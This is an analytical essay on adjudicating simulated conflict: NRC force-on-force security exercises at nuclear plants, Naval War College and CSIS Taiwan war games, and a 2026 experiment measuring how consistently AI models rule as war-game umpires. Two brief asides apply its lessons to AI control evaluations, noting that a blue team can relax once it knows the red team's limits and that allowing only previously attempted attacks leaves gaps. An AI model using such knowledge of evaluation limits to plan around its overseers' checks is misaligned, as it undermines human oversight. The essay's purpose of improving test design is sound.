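The design basis threat sets out how many attackers there are, how well trained they are, and which weapons, equipment and tactics they can use. It also covers vehicle bombs and help from someone who works at the plant. The public version gives only a general outline, including an attack by several well-trained and dedicated people with hand-carried weapons and inside help. The NRC keeps the details secret, so outsiders can't judge for themselves how strong the attacker is.

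The fullest public account of how the NRC wrote the description is *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The first version dates from the late 1970s. The NRC added a vehicle bomb after the World Trade Center bombing and a vehicle intrusion at a nuclear plant, both in 1993. In April 2003, in response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, it increased the number of attackers and the size of the bomb and expanded the list of weapons. The NRC revised the description again in 2007 to allow for attackers splitting into several teams, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities*.

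The NRC does not claim that this is the worst attack possible. A rule from 1967, written with Cuba in mind, excuses plants from defending themselves against an "enemy of the United States". The NRC also leaves it to the government to defend against attacks from the air, although plants must prepare to limit the damage.

In an exercise, the mock attackers can use only as many people as the written description allows, and only the weapons, explosives and tactics it includes. Whoever writes the scenario chooses an attack within these limits.

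### From notice to finding

In 2006 the NRC gave plants 8 to 12 weeks' notice of an inspection. According to an NRC background paper from early 2026, the inspectors spend two separate weeks on site. In the first week they tour the plant, read its defence plan and run drills on a tabletop model to look for weak points. They then write the attack scenarios and pass them to the mock attackers, who plan the details. The plant's staff prepare the instructions for the controllers, who supervise the mock attack. The plant also has two weeks to object to anything it considers unrealistic or outside the design basis threat, so the two sides can argue beforehand about which attacks are allowed.

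In the second week, one group of guards keeps protecting the real plant while another fights the mock attackers. The weapons fire blanks, and laser equipment registers the hits. Before the NRC introduced lasers, it relied on the participants' own judgement of whether a shot had hit. Controllers follow each participant and use agreed simulations for anything that can't be done for real, such as explosions. Adjudication of the shooting is therefore close to rigid, but much of the rest depends on controllers whom the plant itself selects and trains.

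The attackers try to reach a target set and simulate destroying it. A target set is the smallest group of equipment whose loss would probably lead to serious damage to the reactor or its spent fuel. The inspectors then put the result into one of four categories, which the table lists with the latest annual figures from the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*.

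| Outcome | What it means | Exercises in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | The guards protected the target set by carrying out the plant's approved plan | 30 |
| Marginal | The attackers destroyed part of the target set | 1 |
| Ineffective | The plan failed and the attackers destroyed the whole target set | 2 |
| Indeterminate | An anomaly distorted the exercise so much that nobody could determine the result | 0 |
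| Cancelled | Bad weather (two) and a gap in government funding (one) | 3 |

An exercise can be indeterminate because the controllers made serious mistakes, or because the guards won by a method that was not in their plan or training. The staff of the Liverpool games wanted players to improvise good answers. The NRC, however, is testing a plan that every shift must be able to carry out, and one guard's improvisation is poor evidence that the next shift would also win.

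It is hard to see an ineffective exercise as anything except a fail, although the NRC's *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants* says that these exercises "are not pass/fail inspections". The formal penalty is small. The NRC rates inspection findings on a scale from green to red, and every ineffective exercise from 2018 to 2025 led to a green finding, which means "very low" significance. The colour determines how much extra oversight the plant gets, so it does not measure how bad the simulated damage was. More immediately, inspectors stay on site until the plant has corrected the problem or put a stopgap in place.

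### How far plants can be compared

The NRC tests all plants against the same written description of the attacker and uses the same categories for the outcomes. It also supplies the laser equipment, which technicians test and calibrate to a Department of Energy standard. NRC staff considered letting plants use their own lasers, but found that these varied too much in safety and capability. The mock attackers come from two standing teams. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, manages one, and two plant operators manage the other. Because both teams work for the industry they are testing, NRC inspectors and advisers from the military's special operations command supervise them.

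Inspectors write each scenario to probe the weak points of a particular site. This is a good way to find faults, but the results are a poor basis for ranking plants. Two plants that both have effective exercises have held out against different attacks, and either might have lost to the attack the other faced.

### The results

The NRC has run these exercises regularly since 1991, but it long tested each site only about once every eight years. GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2003) called for more frequent exercises, laser equipment, and attackers who had trained in terrorist tactics and would use the full capabilities in the design basis threat. The NRC (2003) complained to a member of Congress that GAO had mischaracterised its inspections and overlooked recent improvements, but it made these changes when it relaunched the programme in November 2004. A plant that did well in the 1990s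 may therefore have beaten an attacker weaker than the one described in the design basis threat, so even a high success rate from those years would be weak evidence.

By November 2005, the NRC had inspected 20 of the 65 sites under the new programme. The NRC told GAO that these sites had generally performed well. GAO read nine of the first 16 reports and found problems in four. In one exercise, the attackers destroyed three of their four targets. At another site, inspectors found that the plant had left several critical areas off its list of targets.

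In 2025 the NRC carried out 18 inspections, 17 at power plants and one at a factory that handles highly enriched uranium. It planned two exercises at each and held 33 of the 36. Thirty (91 per cent) were effective and two (6 per cent) were ineffective. It is not clear from the public report whether both failures were at the same site. From 2018 to 2025 eight exercises were ineffective, with never more than two in a year. The NRC calls this stable, but it gives no yearly totals of exercises alongside these numbers, so readers cannot tell from them whether the failure rate changed.

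Thirty-three exercises are also too few to measure the failure rate precisely. Even if every exercise were equally hard and independent of the others, two failures in 33 would be consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 1 and 20 per cent. The uncertainty is much greater for a single plant. If a plant's guards would lose one in five attacks of this difficulty, they would still win both exercises in an inspection 64 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8), and the plant would then wait about three years for its next inspection. In January 2026 the NRC cut the exercises it runs at each inspection from two to one, which raises this plant's chance of a clean result to 80 per cent. The NRC now also observes an exercise that the plant runs itself.

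### Notice, leaks and volunteer controllers

GAO's staff watched three inspections at two sites and saw several things that could help guards do better than they would in a real attack. The guards knew roughly when to expect a mock attack, because the NRC used the same pattern of day and night exercises each time and the attackers usually started soon after the agreed period began. During a safety check before one exercise, an employee made gestures that may have shown the guards which targets the attackers would go for. At another inspection, guards could see the attackers getting into position.

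The NRC replied that attackers sometimes wait longer, that it had changed the safety checks, and that inspectors were watching for signs of leaks. Some notice is unavoidable because a plant has to put a second guard force on duty and make sure that nobody confuses a mock attack with a real one, but the guards don't need to know the target or the hour.

The controllers affected the results more directly. At one site they were volunteers from the workforce with no background in security. The attackers got inside the protected area in all three exercises there and reached their targets in two, but nobody could be sure whether the guards had "killed" them first. The NRC blamed this uncertainty partly on the controllers' training and partly on problems with the laser equipment, and it ordered a new inspection. The plant spent $37 million on security in the next six months and passed the new inspection.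 NEI has since written guidelines for controllers and set up a training workshop.

The plant was probably safer after spending $37 million, but the second inspection also made better use of the lasers. No one can tell how much of the change in result came from better defence rather than better measurement.

### Who sets the attacker's limits?

The sharpest dispute is about the description of the attacker. For the 2003 revision, NRC staff studied terrorist attacks around the world and screened each capability with questions such as which groups had used it, how often, and how well guarded the targets were. They set the number of attackers within the size range of most known terrorist cells. They considered a larger number but reasoned that a bigger group would be more likely to be noticed before it could attack. This is plausible, but they had little evidence to check it against because intelligence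 about threats to nuclear plants was very limited.

In January 2003 the staff sent a draft to NEI and others for comment. Some of NEI's objections were about the threat, for example that a vehicle bomb as large as the one in the draft was improbable and that the police would probably detect it. Others were about the defence. NEI said that some sites lacked the land to keep such a bomb at a safe distance, and that defending against one of the weapons would initially cost $1 million to $7 million per site. The staff reduced the bomb to the size that NEI had proposed and removed several weapons. They kept one weapon that terrorists had used widely since the 1970s, but the commissioners voted to remove it, along with another that the staff had recommended.

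GAO accepted that the commissioners could consider what a private guard force can reasonably do, but complained that they had never agreed on criteria. One commissioner thought the two weapons were typical of an enemy of the United States, another wanted more study, and a third would have included one of them because he thought plants could afford the defence. GAO also criticised the earlier stage, in which staff assessed the threat while hearing the industry's objections. GAO thought this made it look as if the staff had fitted their assessment to the defence. Danielle Brian of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, went further and told Congress that GAO had documented "inappropriate influence".

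NRC officials replied that the staff had made their changes after further analysis of the intelligence and of what defences were reasonable, not because the industry objected. But GAO found that the intelligence had not changed. The staff also gave two reasons for reducing the size of the bomb: terrorists had rarely used such large ones, and including one would not be reasonable or practical. The second reason is about plants rather than attackers, so it should have had no place in an assessment of the threat.

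The Department of Energy also guards sites where sabotage could release radiation. It and the NRC exchanged information and drew on similar intelligence about the size of terrorist cells and vehicle bombs, but the department's description of the attacker includes weapons that the NRC left out. This is much like two umpires ruling differently on the same moves. Since the agencies knew much the same about terrorists, they most likely disagreed about how much to demand of the defenders.

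The NRC denied that its decisions were arbitrary. Its executive director wrote that detailed criteria could "unduly" restrict the commission's judgement, and that the voting record already explained the decisions. He added that the staff had consulted the industry during the threat assessment only because of the urgency after September 2001. GAO recorded in a follow-up that the NRC later had a different branch evaluate the industry's comments first. The commissioners therefore use free judgement to set the limits on the mock attackers, which stay fixed during an exercise.

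The NRC could have replaced some of those judgements with measurements. The commissioners reduced the load that each attacker could carry, partly because a heavier load might slow the attackers down, and noted that the staff's figure needed more study. The NRC could have timed people carrying different loads, although it could not have used an experiment to find out how many terrorists would attack.

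### The plants write the attack

In February 2026 the debate shifted from the description of the attacker to the scenarios. The NRC staff paper *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) proposed letting plants write their own scenarios. The NRC would still choose the targets, the general line of attack and the capabilities to test, and would have to approve the finished scenario. The staff also planned to limit how many of the attacker's capabilities one scenario can combine, using a scoring method that the industry was developing. They would stop acting out certain tactics that are hard to simulate fairly, and would check for weaknesses to those tactics in other inspections.

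These changes would leave the design basis threat as it is, but exercises would test less of it. The staff reasonably argued that a bad simulation can give one side an unfair advantage and produce an indeterminate result, and that scenarios of similar difficulty would make plants easier to compare. But a 2005 law requires exercises to simulate the design basis threat "to the maximum extent practicable", and the staff admitted that a cap could create the perception that exercises no longer test all of it. The perception would be correct if a real attacker could combine more capabilities than the cap allows.

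The staff also wanted to drop the words "effective" and "ineffective", which they thought had encouraged a "win or lose" mindset. Industry representatives agreed, calling this part of "a more constructive oversight model". Plants would still have to correct any weaknesses, but losing an exercise would no longer be a violation in itself. Inspectors would no longer record formal outcomes, so the NRC's annual report would have to change, and the figures for 2025 may be among the last of their kind.

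In the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), the commissioners approved in April the new role for plants and the end of the old labels. They rejected the staff's request to return to two NRC-run exercises per inspection. They also went beyond the staff's proposal and decided that, after the current cycle ends in 2028, the plant will run a single exercise and the NRC will only observe it. The plant may also have to provide the mock attackers and the laser equipment.

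Edwin Lyman, a physicist who follows nuclear security for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, called the future exercises "akin to a professional wrestling match" in *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026). He argued that plants would have a conflict of interest, which the 2005 law requires the NRC to mitigate. The NRC defends its approach in *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026), citing 25 years of experience and noting that it will still review and approve the scenarios. That is a fair answer for the current cycle. The commissioners have asked for a plan for the period after 2028, due by June 2028.

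Lyman's prediction is untested, but some evidence from NRC staff supports him. They wrote that exercises still reveal weaknesses that do not appear in a plant's documents, and that inspectors keep finding deficiencies at plants that have already been through several rounds. Plants have also run their own exercises every year, which evidently missed some problems.

In June the NRC (2026) proposed a wider revision of its security rules. Each guard would have to join one of the plant's own full exercises every three years instead of every year, and plants would no longer need a fixed minimum number of armed responders. The NRC estimates that the whole package, which also covers matters such as drug testing, would save the industry up to about $1 billion over 30 years. Lyman said saving owners money was the clear objective, while the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the rule focused on credible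 risks.

### An attacker outside the description

GAO concluded in 2006 that plants had essentially designed their security around the design basis threat, so their ability to stop a real attack depends on how closely it matches that written description. Guards at the plant that later spent $37 million took the description literally. In two of the plant's three exercises, they left their assigned posts once they had accounted for the number of attackers in the design basis threat, so an additional attacker would have met a weaker defence than the others had.

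A bridge that carries 40 tonnes in a test will probably carry 41. We can be less sure that guards who pass a test could stop a slightly stronger attacker, because they know the test's limit and can plan around it. Similarly, the blue team in an AI control evaluation could relax after the red team's last attempt if it knew how many attempts the red team had.

A pass is still some evidence that a plant could stop an attacker slightly stronger than the one described, because most plants have had more armed responders than the NRC required and some have added detection equipment that they did not need to install. But an exercise ends as soon as the guards stop the attack, so an early win leaves the inner defences untested. NEI itself suggested letting the attackers carry on through each layer, which would show how much a plant had in reserve. By 2006 the commission had also approved voluntary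 exercises with an attacker stronger than the design basis threat, but only for plants that had clearly won their first two exercises. These exercises could therefore reveal least about the plants with the smallest reserves.

A pass is hardly evidence that a plant could withstand a different kind of attack, such as one from the air. The NRC holds that private guards cannot be expected to fight off every enemy and that the government has to deal with the rest. That division of labour is reasonable, and under it a pass suggests that the plant has done its share. It doesn't show whether the government could do its share, because force-on-force exercises do not directly test the response of the police or any other outside agency.

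## Repeated war games with published tables: the Naval War College and the CSIS Taiwan games

A nuclear plant faces only one or two mock attacks every three years, so its result may depend heavily on luck. War gamers can replay a battle far more often because they do not need a second guard force each time. Two American programmes have done this with fixed tables: a classified one at the US Naval War College and a public one at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research organisation. Their repeated games are good evidence of how much a result depends on the players and on the designers' assumptions, but weaker evidence about real wars, because every repeat uses nearly the same rules and so has the same errors.

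### The Halsey games

The Naval War College has two groups of student officers who replay the same few wars year after year. Halsey Alfa, which began in 2003, studies a war with a strong rival navy in the Pacific. Halsey Bravo, which began in 2007, studies an unconventional threat at sea in the Middle East. Craig Koerner, who works on the Halsey programme, described it at the 2022 forum that Burns and colleagues recorded. About 15 students take part full-time, and two-thirds of them have played before. They work through two or three baseline scenarios, set one to three years ahead, with real geography and weapons.

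The aim is to find out what works best for each side. Neither Red nor Blue has to follow its navy's doctrine, which Koerner thinks makes the players more creative and less predictable. They also have no time limit, so they can think about each move. Adjudicators assess every shot, singly or in batches, using spreadsheets that both teams can open. The figures in the spreadsheets come from real operations, exercises, weapons tests, campaign studies and intelligence. Koerner calls the method semi-rigid, so the spreadsheets do not decide every outcome.

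Players who can see the odds can plan more precisely than a real commander could, as Reisswitz feared when he added dice to his game. But both teams have the same advantage, and a student who doubts a number can challenge it before the battle instead of complaining afterwards.

The adjudicators also use a book of combat assessments from earlier Halsey games, which is a riskier source for the tables than the others. It keeps rulings consistent from year to year, but a mistake in an early game could become a precedent and seem better supported each time somebody reused it.

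Koerner says that the repeated games show recurring patterns, including many ways to "get you killed very quickly". A pattern that recurs with different players is unlikely to be one student's mistake. Koerner also acknowledges that the tables handle scouting, hiding from scouts, and human confusion badly. A real headquarters with too much going on might overlook a vulnerable ship, which he says is extremely hard to model. If the tables leave out such confusion, replaying the scenario will not show its effects. Outsiders cannot check any of this, because the games are secret and only the players see the tables.

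### Ten seconds an order

The college's large games rely on expert judgement instead. At the forum, Pete Pellegrino gave the example of Global 14B, the game in which players submitted an average of 683 orders per move. It appears to belong with Global 14, a classified game about a Pacific conflict that Defense One's *Are Naval Forces on the Right Path?* (2021) describes. Admiral Mike Gilday, then head of the US Navy, called Global 14 "a gut check" on how the navy planned to fight and what it was buying.

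One person judging all these orders in the usual two hours would have had about ten seconds for each, or seven if sorting them took a third of the time, as Pellegrino said it can. In practice a cell of experts shares the work, often by type of warfare, and looks for patterns across many orders. The cell in Global 14B returned 214 pieces of feedback per move, roughly one for every three orders. A player would have found it hard to trace what a particular order had achieved.

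This was probably good enough for a rough check of intuitions, but it would be a poor way to test whether a particular tactic works. The forum's account does not mention anyone judging a set of orders twice to see whether the rulings changed.

The comparison with the Halsey games is not a clean test of the two styles, however, because the Halsey groups have a handful of players and no time limit, while Global 14B had many players and a fixed schedule. Prussian officers complained that tables made play too slow, and the Halsey groups largely avoid that problem by taking as long as they need.

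The college later used computers to calculate results in a large game. Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk, in *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age*, describe Global 21, which had more than 700 participants and ran for nine 20-hour days. They call modelling and simulation the "heartbeat" of its adjudication and say that the game's objectives required more accurate combat results.

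### How CSIS built its rules

*The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2023) reports 24 runs of a war game about whether China could successfully invade Taiwan in 2026. People played the commanders, and rules decided the combat. Each turn covered three and a half days, so that a group could play several weeks of war in one day. Players moved squadrons of aircraft and groups of ships around a map of the western Pacific, and battalions around a more detailed map of Taiwan.

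The authors preferred rules to expert rulings because, when two people's judgements conflict, there is little basis for choosing between them, and nobody can repeat the reasoning. They also wanted to avoid umpires' bias.

The CSIS team used two methods to write the rules. The "method of history" starts from similar past operations. For example, the team studied the landings at Normandy, Okinawa and the Falklands to estimate how fast China could land troops. This method accounts for the confusion of real operations but works poorly for new weapons. The "method of Pks" (short for "probability of kill") calculates the outcome of a battle from the performance of individual weapons. It suits missiles but leaves out morale and confusion. Most of the rules combined the two methods.

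Two designers can still write very different fixed rules. In Assassin's Mace, a game that US war colleges use for teaching, an American F-35 fighter attacking a Chinese J-20 destroys it half the time. Cancian and colleagues thought this far too high, because air forces in most wars have lost aircraft on fewer than 1 per cent of sorties, and on about 2 per cent in the Battle of Britain. The CSIS game also uses fixed rules for air losses, but a player of both games would learn different lessons about how long an air force lasts.

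The team left some room for judgement. Umpires ruled on plausible moves that the rules did not cover, and the staff decided at the end who was winning. In the executive summary, the team states that the same rules applied in every run, but in a later chapter it acknowledges slight changes along the way. For example, it changed the starting forces after players with experience in the Pacific pointed out that the US Navy always keeps submarines in the Philippine Sea. This made the game more realistic but made the early and late runs slightly harder to compare.

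### Checking the missile table

The study explains one of its tables in full, the one for Chinese supersonic missiles fired at a group of American warships in salvos of 25. The team estimated from launches in the 1991 Gulf War that 15 per cent of missiles fail early. The ships fire two interceptors at each remaining missile, and each interceptor has a 0.7 chance of hitting, so the chance that at least one hits is 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91. Faulty guidance makes 10 per cent of missiles miss, and the ships' last defences, including electronic jamming, are 70 per cent effective. The team also added a 5 per cent chance of a disastrous mistake by the attacker and the same chance of one by the defender.

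For each salvo, someone rolls a 20-sided die. A roll of 1 to 6 means no hits, 7 to 13 means one hit, 14 to 17 means two, and 18 or 19 means three, while a 20 destroys the whole group of ships. In the published example, bombers fire four salvos at three ships and the rolls are 13, 3, 15 and 2. The result is three hits, one on each ship, which puts the whole group out of action.

Anyone can check the table against these inputs, and the two do not match. The chance that a missile gets through is 0.85 × 0.09 × 0.9 × 0.3, or about 0.021, so all 25 would fail about 59 per cent of the time. With the two kinds of disaster included, the ships should escape unharmed from about 58 per cent of salvos, but in the table they escape from only 30 per cent.

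The results closely match the table if the last defences let 70 per cent of missiles through instead of stopping 70 per cent. The ships then escape from 31 per cent of salvos, and the chances of one, two and three hits are all within about two percentage points of the table. So the team probably either entered the 70 per cent the wrong way round or described it wrongly in the text.

If the table is wrong, ships in the game were easier to hit than the team intended. Real ships may be even easier to hit. The study cites a count of missile attacks on warships since 1967, in which 34 of the 124 missiles fired at alert, defended ships hit them, or 27 per cent. In the game, 7.4 per cent of supersonic missiles hit. The study says its assumptions about interceptors looked optimistic.

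Nobody would have discovered any of this if an expert had simply ruled that three missiles got through. But not all of the rules can be checked this way. One author holds a security clearance, so some of the models had to stay private until officials reviewed them.

### Twenty-four runs, or twenty-six

The team first gave every assumption its most likely value and played that version three times. In the other runs, it changed one or more assumptions. The table shows the results. It includes two counts of the runs because the study's results chapter and appendix give different numbers.

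| Assumptions | Runs (results chapter) | Runs (appendix) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely values | 3 | 3 | Two clear Chinese defeats, one stalemate leaning against China |
| Less favourable to Taiwan | 19 | 18 | Three clear Chinese defeats; seven stalemates leaning against China, two undecided and three leaning towards China; the rest unexplained |
| More favourable to Taiwan | 2 | 1 | Clear Chinese defeat |
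| Taiwan fights alone | 1 | 1 | Chinese victory after ten weeks |
| Japan neutral, US bombers ineffective | 1 | 1 | Chinese victory |
| Total | 26 | 24 | |

The appendix is probably right about the total, since the authors say throughout that they ran 24 games. But the results chapter describes two runs with assumptions that favoured Taiwan, and the appendix lists only one of them. The chapter also mentions 13 stalemates but accounts for only 12. These slips do not change the main result, which is that China never clearly won a run in which Taiwan resisted, the United States joined in and American aircraft could use bases in Japan.

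There were 22 such runs by the appendix's count, and none ended in a Chinese victory. Even if they had been independent trials of the same war, that result would be consistent with a true chance of Chinese victory of up to about 13 per cent. Most runs stopped after about three weeks of fighting, so the stalemates are partly the staff's forecasts of how the war would have ended.

### What changed when the players changed

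In one run, the Chinese player tried to defend the mainland coast and invade Taiwan at the same time, and lost the invasion fleet in a single turn. Later players tried other strategies and did much better, so the team could tell that the early loss was unusual. Somebody who had played only the early game would have concluded that an invasion was hopeless from the first day.

The three runs with the most likely assumptions best show how much the players and the dice mattered, because nothing else changed. China failed in all three, but the United States lost 168 aircraft in one of them and 372 in another. In the runs less favourable to Taiwan, American losses ranged from 90 aircraft to 774. The authors attribute this variation mainly to strategy, because aggressive players rushed aircraft to bases near Taiwan and lost them there. China's failure is therefore a much more reproducible finding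 than any particular casualty figure.

The team used both its own members and outsiders as players. Its own members knew the weapons and played quickly, but tended to settle on strategies they believed were best. Outsiders brought new ideas, most of which failed, though a few worked. A game played only by its designers could easily have produced consistent results just because nobody tried anything else.

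### What changed when the assumptions changed

The team identified 25 uncertain assumptions. Even if each had only two possible values, testing every combination would take 2^25, or about 33.5 million, games, so the team usually changed several assumptions at once. This is a sensible way to cover many assumptions, but it makes it hard to tell which change affected the outcome.

The closest thing to a clean comparison involves the JASSM-ER, a long-range American cruise missile launched from aircraft. It can hit targets on land, but it was unclear whether it could hit moving ships. The team first assumed that it could, to a limited extent, and then played several games in which it could not. The results chapter reports three games with only this change, though the appendix lists four. According to the results chapter, China clearly lost one of the three, compared with two out of three before.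 The difference is one game, which could easily be chance.

The authors had better reasons for thinking that the missile mattered. In each of the first three runs, the United States used all of its roughly 450 long-range anti-ship missiles within a week, and thousands of JASSM-ERs were the obvious substitute. The shortage became apparent during play, and its seriousness can be shown by arithmetic, so the conclusion does not depend on counting wins.

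The same is true of the bases in Japan. Cancian and colleagues rate Japanese neutrality as one of the two most important assumptions, but they tested it in a single run, in which American bombers were also ineffective. China had repeatedly failed to win against American intervention, and they designed that run to find out what a Chinese win would take. Looking for conditions that overturn a result is good practice, and one game is enough to show that such conditions exist. Geography is a stronger reason to believe the ranking, because without Japan most American fighters are too far away to do much. Cancian and colleagues say they do not claim to have isolated cause and effect.

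### Errors that every run shares

About 90 per cent of the American and allied aircraft lost in the 24 games were lost on the ground, to missiles. The authors used this to argue for stronger shelters and for cheaper fighters in larger numbers. The pattern recurred from game to game, but each game used the same model of an attack on an airfield, which compared the area that China's missiles could cover with the area available for parking. If the model overstated the damage, it did so in every game. Checking it would require a study of runways and warheads rather than more games.

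The authors warn against this confusion. They note that their finding that China can cover Japan's military airfields with missiles came from their modelling, not from the war game.

Correcting an error shared by nearly every run can also strengthen a conclusion. According to the appendix, 23 of the 24 runs used the optimistic figures for ships' defences. Weaker defences would have hurt China more, because China had far more ships within reach of missiles. Correcting the error would therefore probably strengthen the finding that the invasion fails, although it would also raise American losses at sea.

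The limits on what players could try are harder to assess. The game allowed only capabilities that a country had already demonstrated or had concrete plans to field. Players often proposed imaginative cyber attacks, special operations and new weapons, and the team rejected any that did not meet this standard. A cyber attack could cut the power at some Chinese ports for a turn, for example, but it could not disable a side's military command systems.

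The study quotes a counterexample from General John Hyten, then the second most senior officer in the US armed forces, who said that an American plan had "failed miserably" in a classified game, partly because "the blue team lost access to its networks almost immediately". He did not explain how this had happened. Players in the CSIS game could not attempt an attack on that scale, so its 24 runs provide no evidence of how likely such an attack is or how much damage it would do.

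CSIS's rule is defensible, because an umpire who accepts every claim about secret weapons can make either side win. Before the Gulf War, American planners similarly credited Iraq's army with Soviet levels of skill, and they greatly overestimated American casualties. But a rule that requires a precedent also excludes any attack that nobody has carried out yet. A control evaluation would have the same gap if its organisers allowed only attacks that some AI system had already attempted. CSIS could have kept its rule for most runs and tested one of the rejected ideas in an extra run, as it did with Japanese neutrality.

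### Objections to the method

Some war gamers deny that a game can answer this kind of question. Peter Perla and several co-authors argued in 2019 that games should raise questions for exercises and mathematical analysis to examine. Ed McGrady, another war gamer, thinks games work best as a way of telling stories. Cancian and colleagues reply that games have different purposes, and that problems come from designing a game for one purpose and using it for another. They also say they are exploring a range of plausible outcomes, not predicting the future.

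Jeremy Sepinsky made a more specific objection at the 2022 forum, though not about this study. He argued that people cannot predict their own future decisions, and that this error is so large that better combat models barely improve a game's accuracy. The CSIS results suggest that this is true of only some findings. American aircraft losses depended heavily on the players' choices. But China lost at least 90 per cent of its landing fleet in all three runs with the most likely assumptions, although the Chinese teams tried different strategies. The combat model probably matters more than the players' choices for that result.

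The authors also expected officials to object that no game can be accurate without secret data. They reply that much of the necessary information is now public and that secret figures can be badly wrong because few people can check them. For example, classified tests of the AIM-9J missile suggested a hit rate of 92 per cent before the US Air Force took it to Vietnam, where the real rate was 13 per cent. This is a good reason to distrust secret figures and any fixed table built on them.

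Leaks from classified games suggest that the United States often does badly in them. Cancian and colleagues think one reason may be that these games rely on a control cell's judgement. They also suggest that the Pentagon may choose hard cases on purpose, stop after the first few days, or overestimate China. Any of these could explain the poor results, so the results are not evidence that rules are more accurate than umpires.

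### The blockade games

In 2025 the same three authors published CSIS's *Lights Out?*, a study of a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. It gives a total of 26 games, which matches the breakdown in the copy of the report on The Republic of Agora (2025) of 21 games at preset levels of escalation and five "free-play" games. The study seems to be the centre's latest on a Taiwan game, as CSIS's *Wargaming and Scenarios* page lists no newer one.

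In the 21 preset games, the team fixed how far each side would go and did not let either escalate or back down. The authors did not think that a real blockade would stay at one level. They wanted to see who had the advantage at each level, and therefore who would be tempted to go further. In the five free-play games, players could escalate as they liked. ("Free play" is about the players' choices and does not imply free adjudication.)

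The preset games are better than the free-play games for measuring losses. According to Overt Defense's *What If China Blockaded of Taiwan?* (2025), the United States lost hundreds of aircraft and dozens of warships at the more violent levels, and Chinese losses were often greater. Taiwan News reports that both sides suffered casualties in every scenario, with or without foreign intervention. The team would have learned nothing about the more violent levels from a free-play game that ended in an early compromise.

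Only the free-play games could show players choosing to escalate. Overt Defense reports that most teams were reluctant to escalate but did so anyway, and two of the five games became full-scale wars. Taiwan News wrote that, according to CSIS, a blockade was likely to grow into a larger conflict in almost every scenario. The rules of the preset games prevented players from escalating, so those games can support that claim only indirectly, by showing that a side had a military reason to escalate.

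Two of the five games led to war, but five games are too few to give a useful probability, since the true rate could be anywhere from about 5 to 85 per cent. The games do show that players who want to avoid a major war can still end up in one, which CSIS could not have seen in any number of preset games.

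## AI systems as umpires: a 2026 experiment that measured the cost of free judgement

CSIS chose fixed tables partly because nobody can repeat an expert's reasoning. An AI umpire's ruling is at least easy to repeat, because the same model can judge a move twice without remembering its first answer. Epstein (2026) used this repeatability in *Thumb on the scale* to measure how much more an umpire's rulings vary when it does not have to start from a rulebook. AI developers face the same question, because they often have one AI grade another's work when the task has no single correct answer. Epstein argues that researchers studying these AI judges mostly ask which model to use and rarely ask how much freedom to give it.

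### One action, one roll

Daniel Epstein reused the logs of an exercise published by the Long Game Project, a consultancy he founded that runs war games and similar exercises. In it, seven roles, including an AI lab, a regulator and outside investigators, respond over six monthly turns to an incident in which AI agents broke into another company's servers. Epstein used nine games, three for each of three standards of evidence about the agents' intentions. The players followed a fixed script and submitted 42 actions per game, or 378 in all.

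For each action, the player states the chance of success as a percentage and lists reasons for and against. (Tom Mouat, who heads a British military school of war gaming, gives one argument for percentages in *Dice, Risk & Adjudication*: no adjective means a 30 per cent chance to most people.) The rulebook turns the percentage into a difficulty:

difficulty = (100 − stated percentage) ÷ 5, rounded, + 1

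The rulebook gives each action a difficulty between 1 and 20 and a modifier. The modifier is the number of reasons for the action minus the number against, limited to the range from −3 to +3, plus an adjustment for the player's resources. The action succeeds if the roll of a 20-sided die plus the modifier equals or exceeds the difficulty.

In Epstein's example, a player claims a 60 per cent chance, so the difficulty is 40 ÷ 5 + 1 = 9. The die shows 10 and the modifier is +2, for a total of 12, so the action succeeds. Epstein then gave the same action and roll to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and let it rule freely. It set the difficulty at 12 with no modifier, so the action failed. The chance of success was 70 per cent under the rulebook and 45 per cent under Gemini's ruling, so the outcomes would have differed on any roll from 7 to 11, a quarter of the time.

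Because Epstein kept every original roll, any changed outcome came from the adjudicator. He compared four kinds of adjudicator. The rigid one applied only the rulebook. The semi-rigid judge could adjust the rulebook's numbers within limits if it gave a reason, while the free judge set the difficulty itself and treated the player's percentage as one more claim. The fourth was a panel of four models from four companies, which each ruled freely, and the median of their odds became the ruling. For one action, the models set difficulties of 14, 11, 17 and 12. These difficulties alone overstate the disagreement, because the models also chose different modifiers of 3, 3, 9 and 6. The resulting odds were 50, 65, 65 and 75 per cent, so the panel's ruling was 65 per cent.

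This rulebook is less independent than a table of torpedo ranges, because the difficulty depends on the player's own claim. Players claimed a 58.5 per cent chance of success on average, and the rulebook raised it to 74.3 per cent, presumably because they listed more reasons for their actions than against them. Live players would soon learn to claim high odds and list three extra advantages, but scripted players could not exploit the rule.

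### How often a judge disagreed with itself

Epstein had Gemini and Anthropic's Opus 5 judge all the actions again. The table shows the share of outcomes that changed and the effect of replacing one model with the other.

| What changed | Semi-rigid | Free |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: Opus 5 ruled again | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Nothing: Gemini 3.1 Pro ruled again | 6.1% | 13.5% |
| Gemini replaced Opus | 7.7% | 17.5% |
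| Disagreement to expect from the two models' noise alone | 4.4% | 14.7% |

On a second run, Opus changed about 11 of the 378 outcomes when it started from the rulebook and about 60 when it ruled freely. Epstein had expected a judge tied to a number to vary less, so the new finding is the size of the difference, which was 13 percentage points for Opus and 7.4 for Gemini.

Semi-rigid judges could be consistent even when they often changed the rulebook's numbers. Under the same instructions, Gemini kept the rulebook's difficulty in 92.9 per cent of its semi-rigid rulings and Opus in only 16.4 per cent. Yet Opus's rulings were more repeatable than Gemini's, so Opus apparently made much the same adjustments each time.

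The second runs took place six weeks after the first, and the companies may have altered their models in between. Epstein accidentally started each of Opus's repeats twice, which gave him three runs to compare. Every pair of free runs differed on 14 to 17 per cent of outcomes, including the two from the same day, so updates to the model cannot explain most of the variation in Opus's rulings. He had no comparable same-day runs for Gemini.

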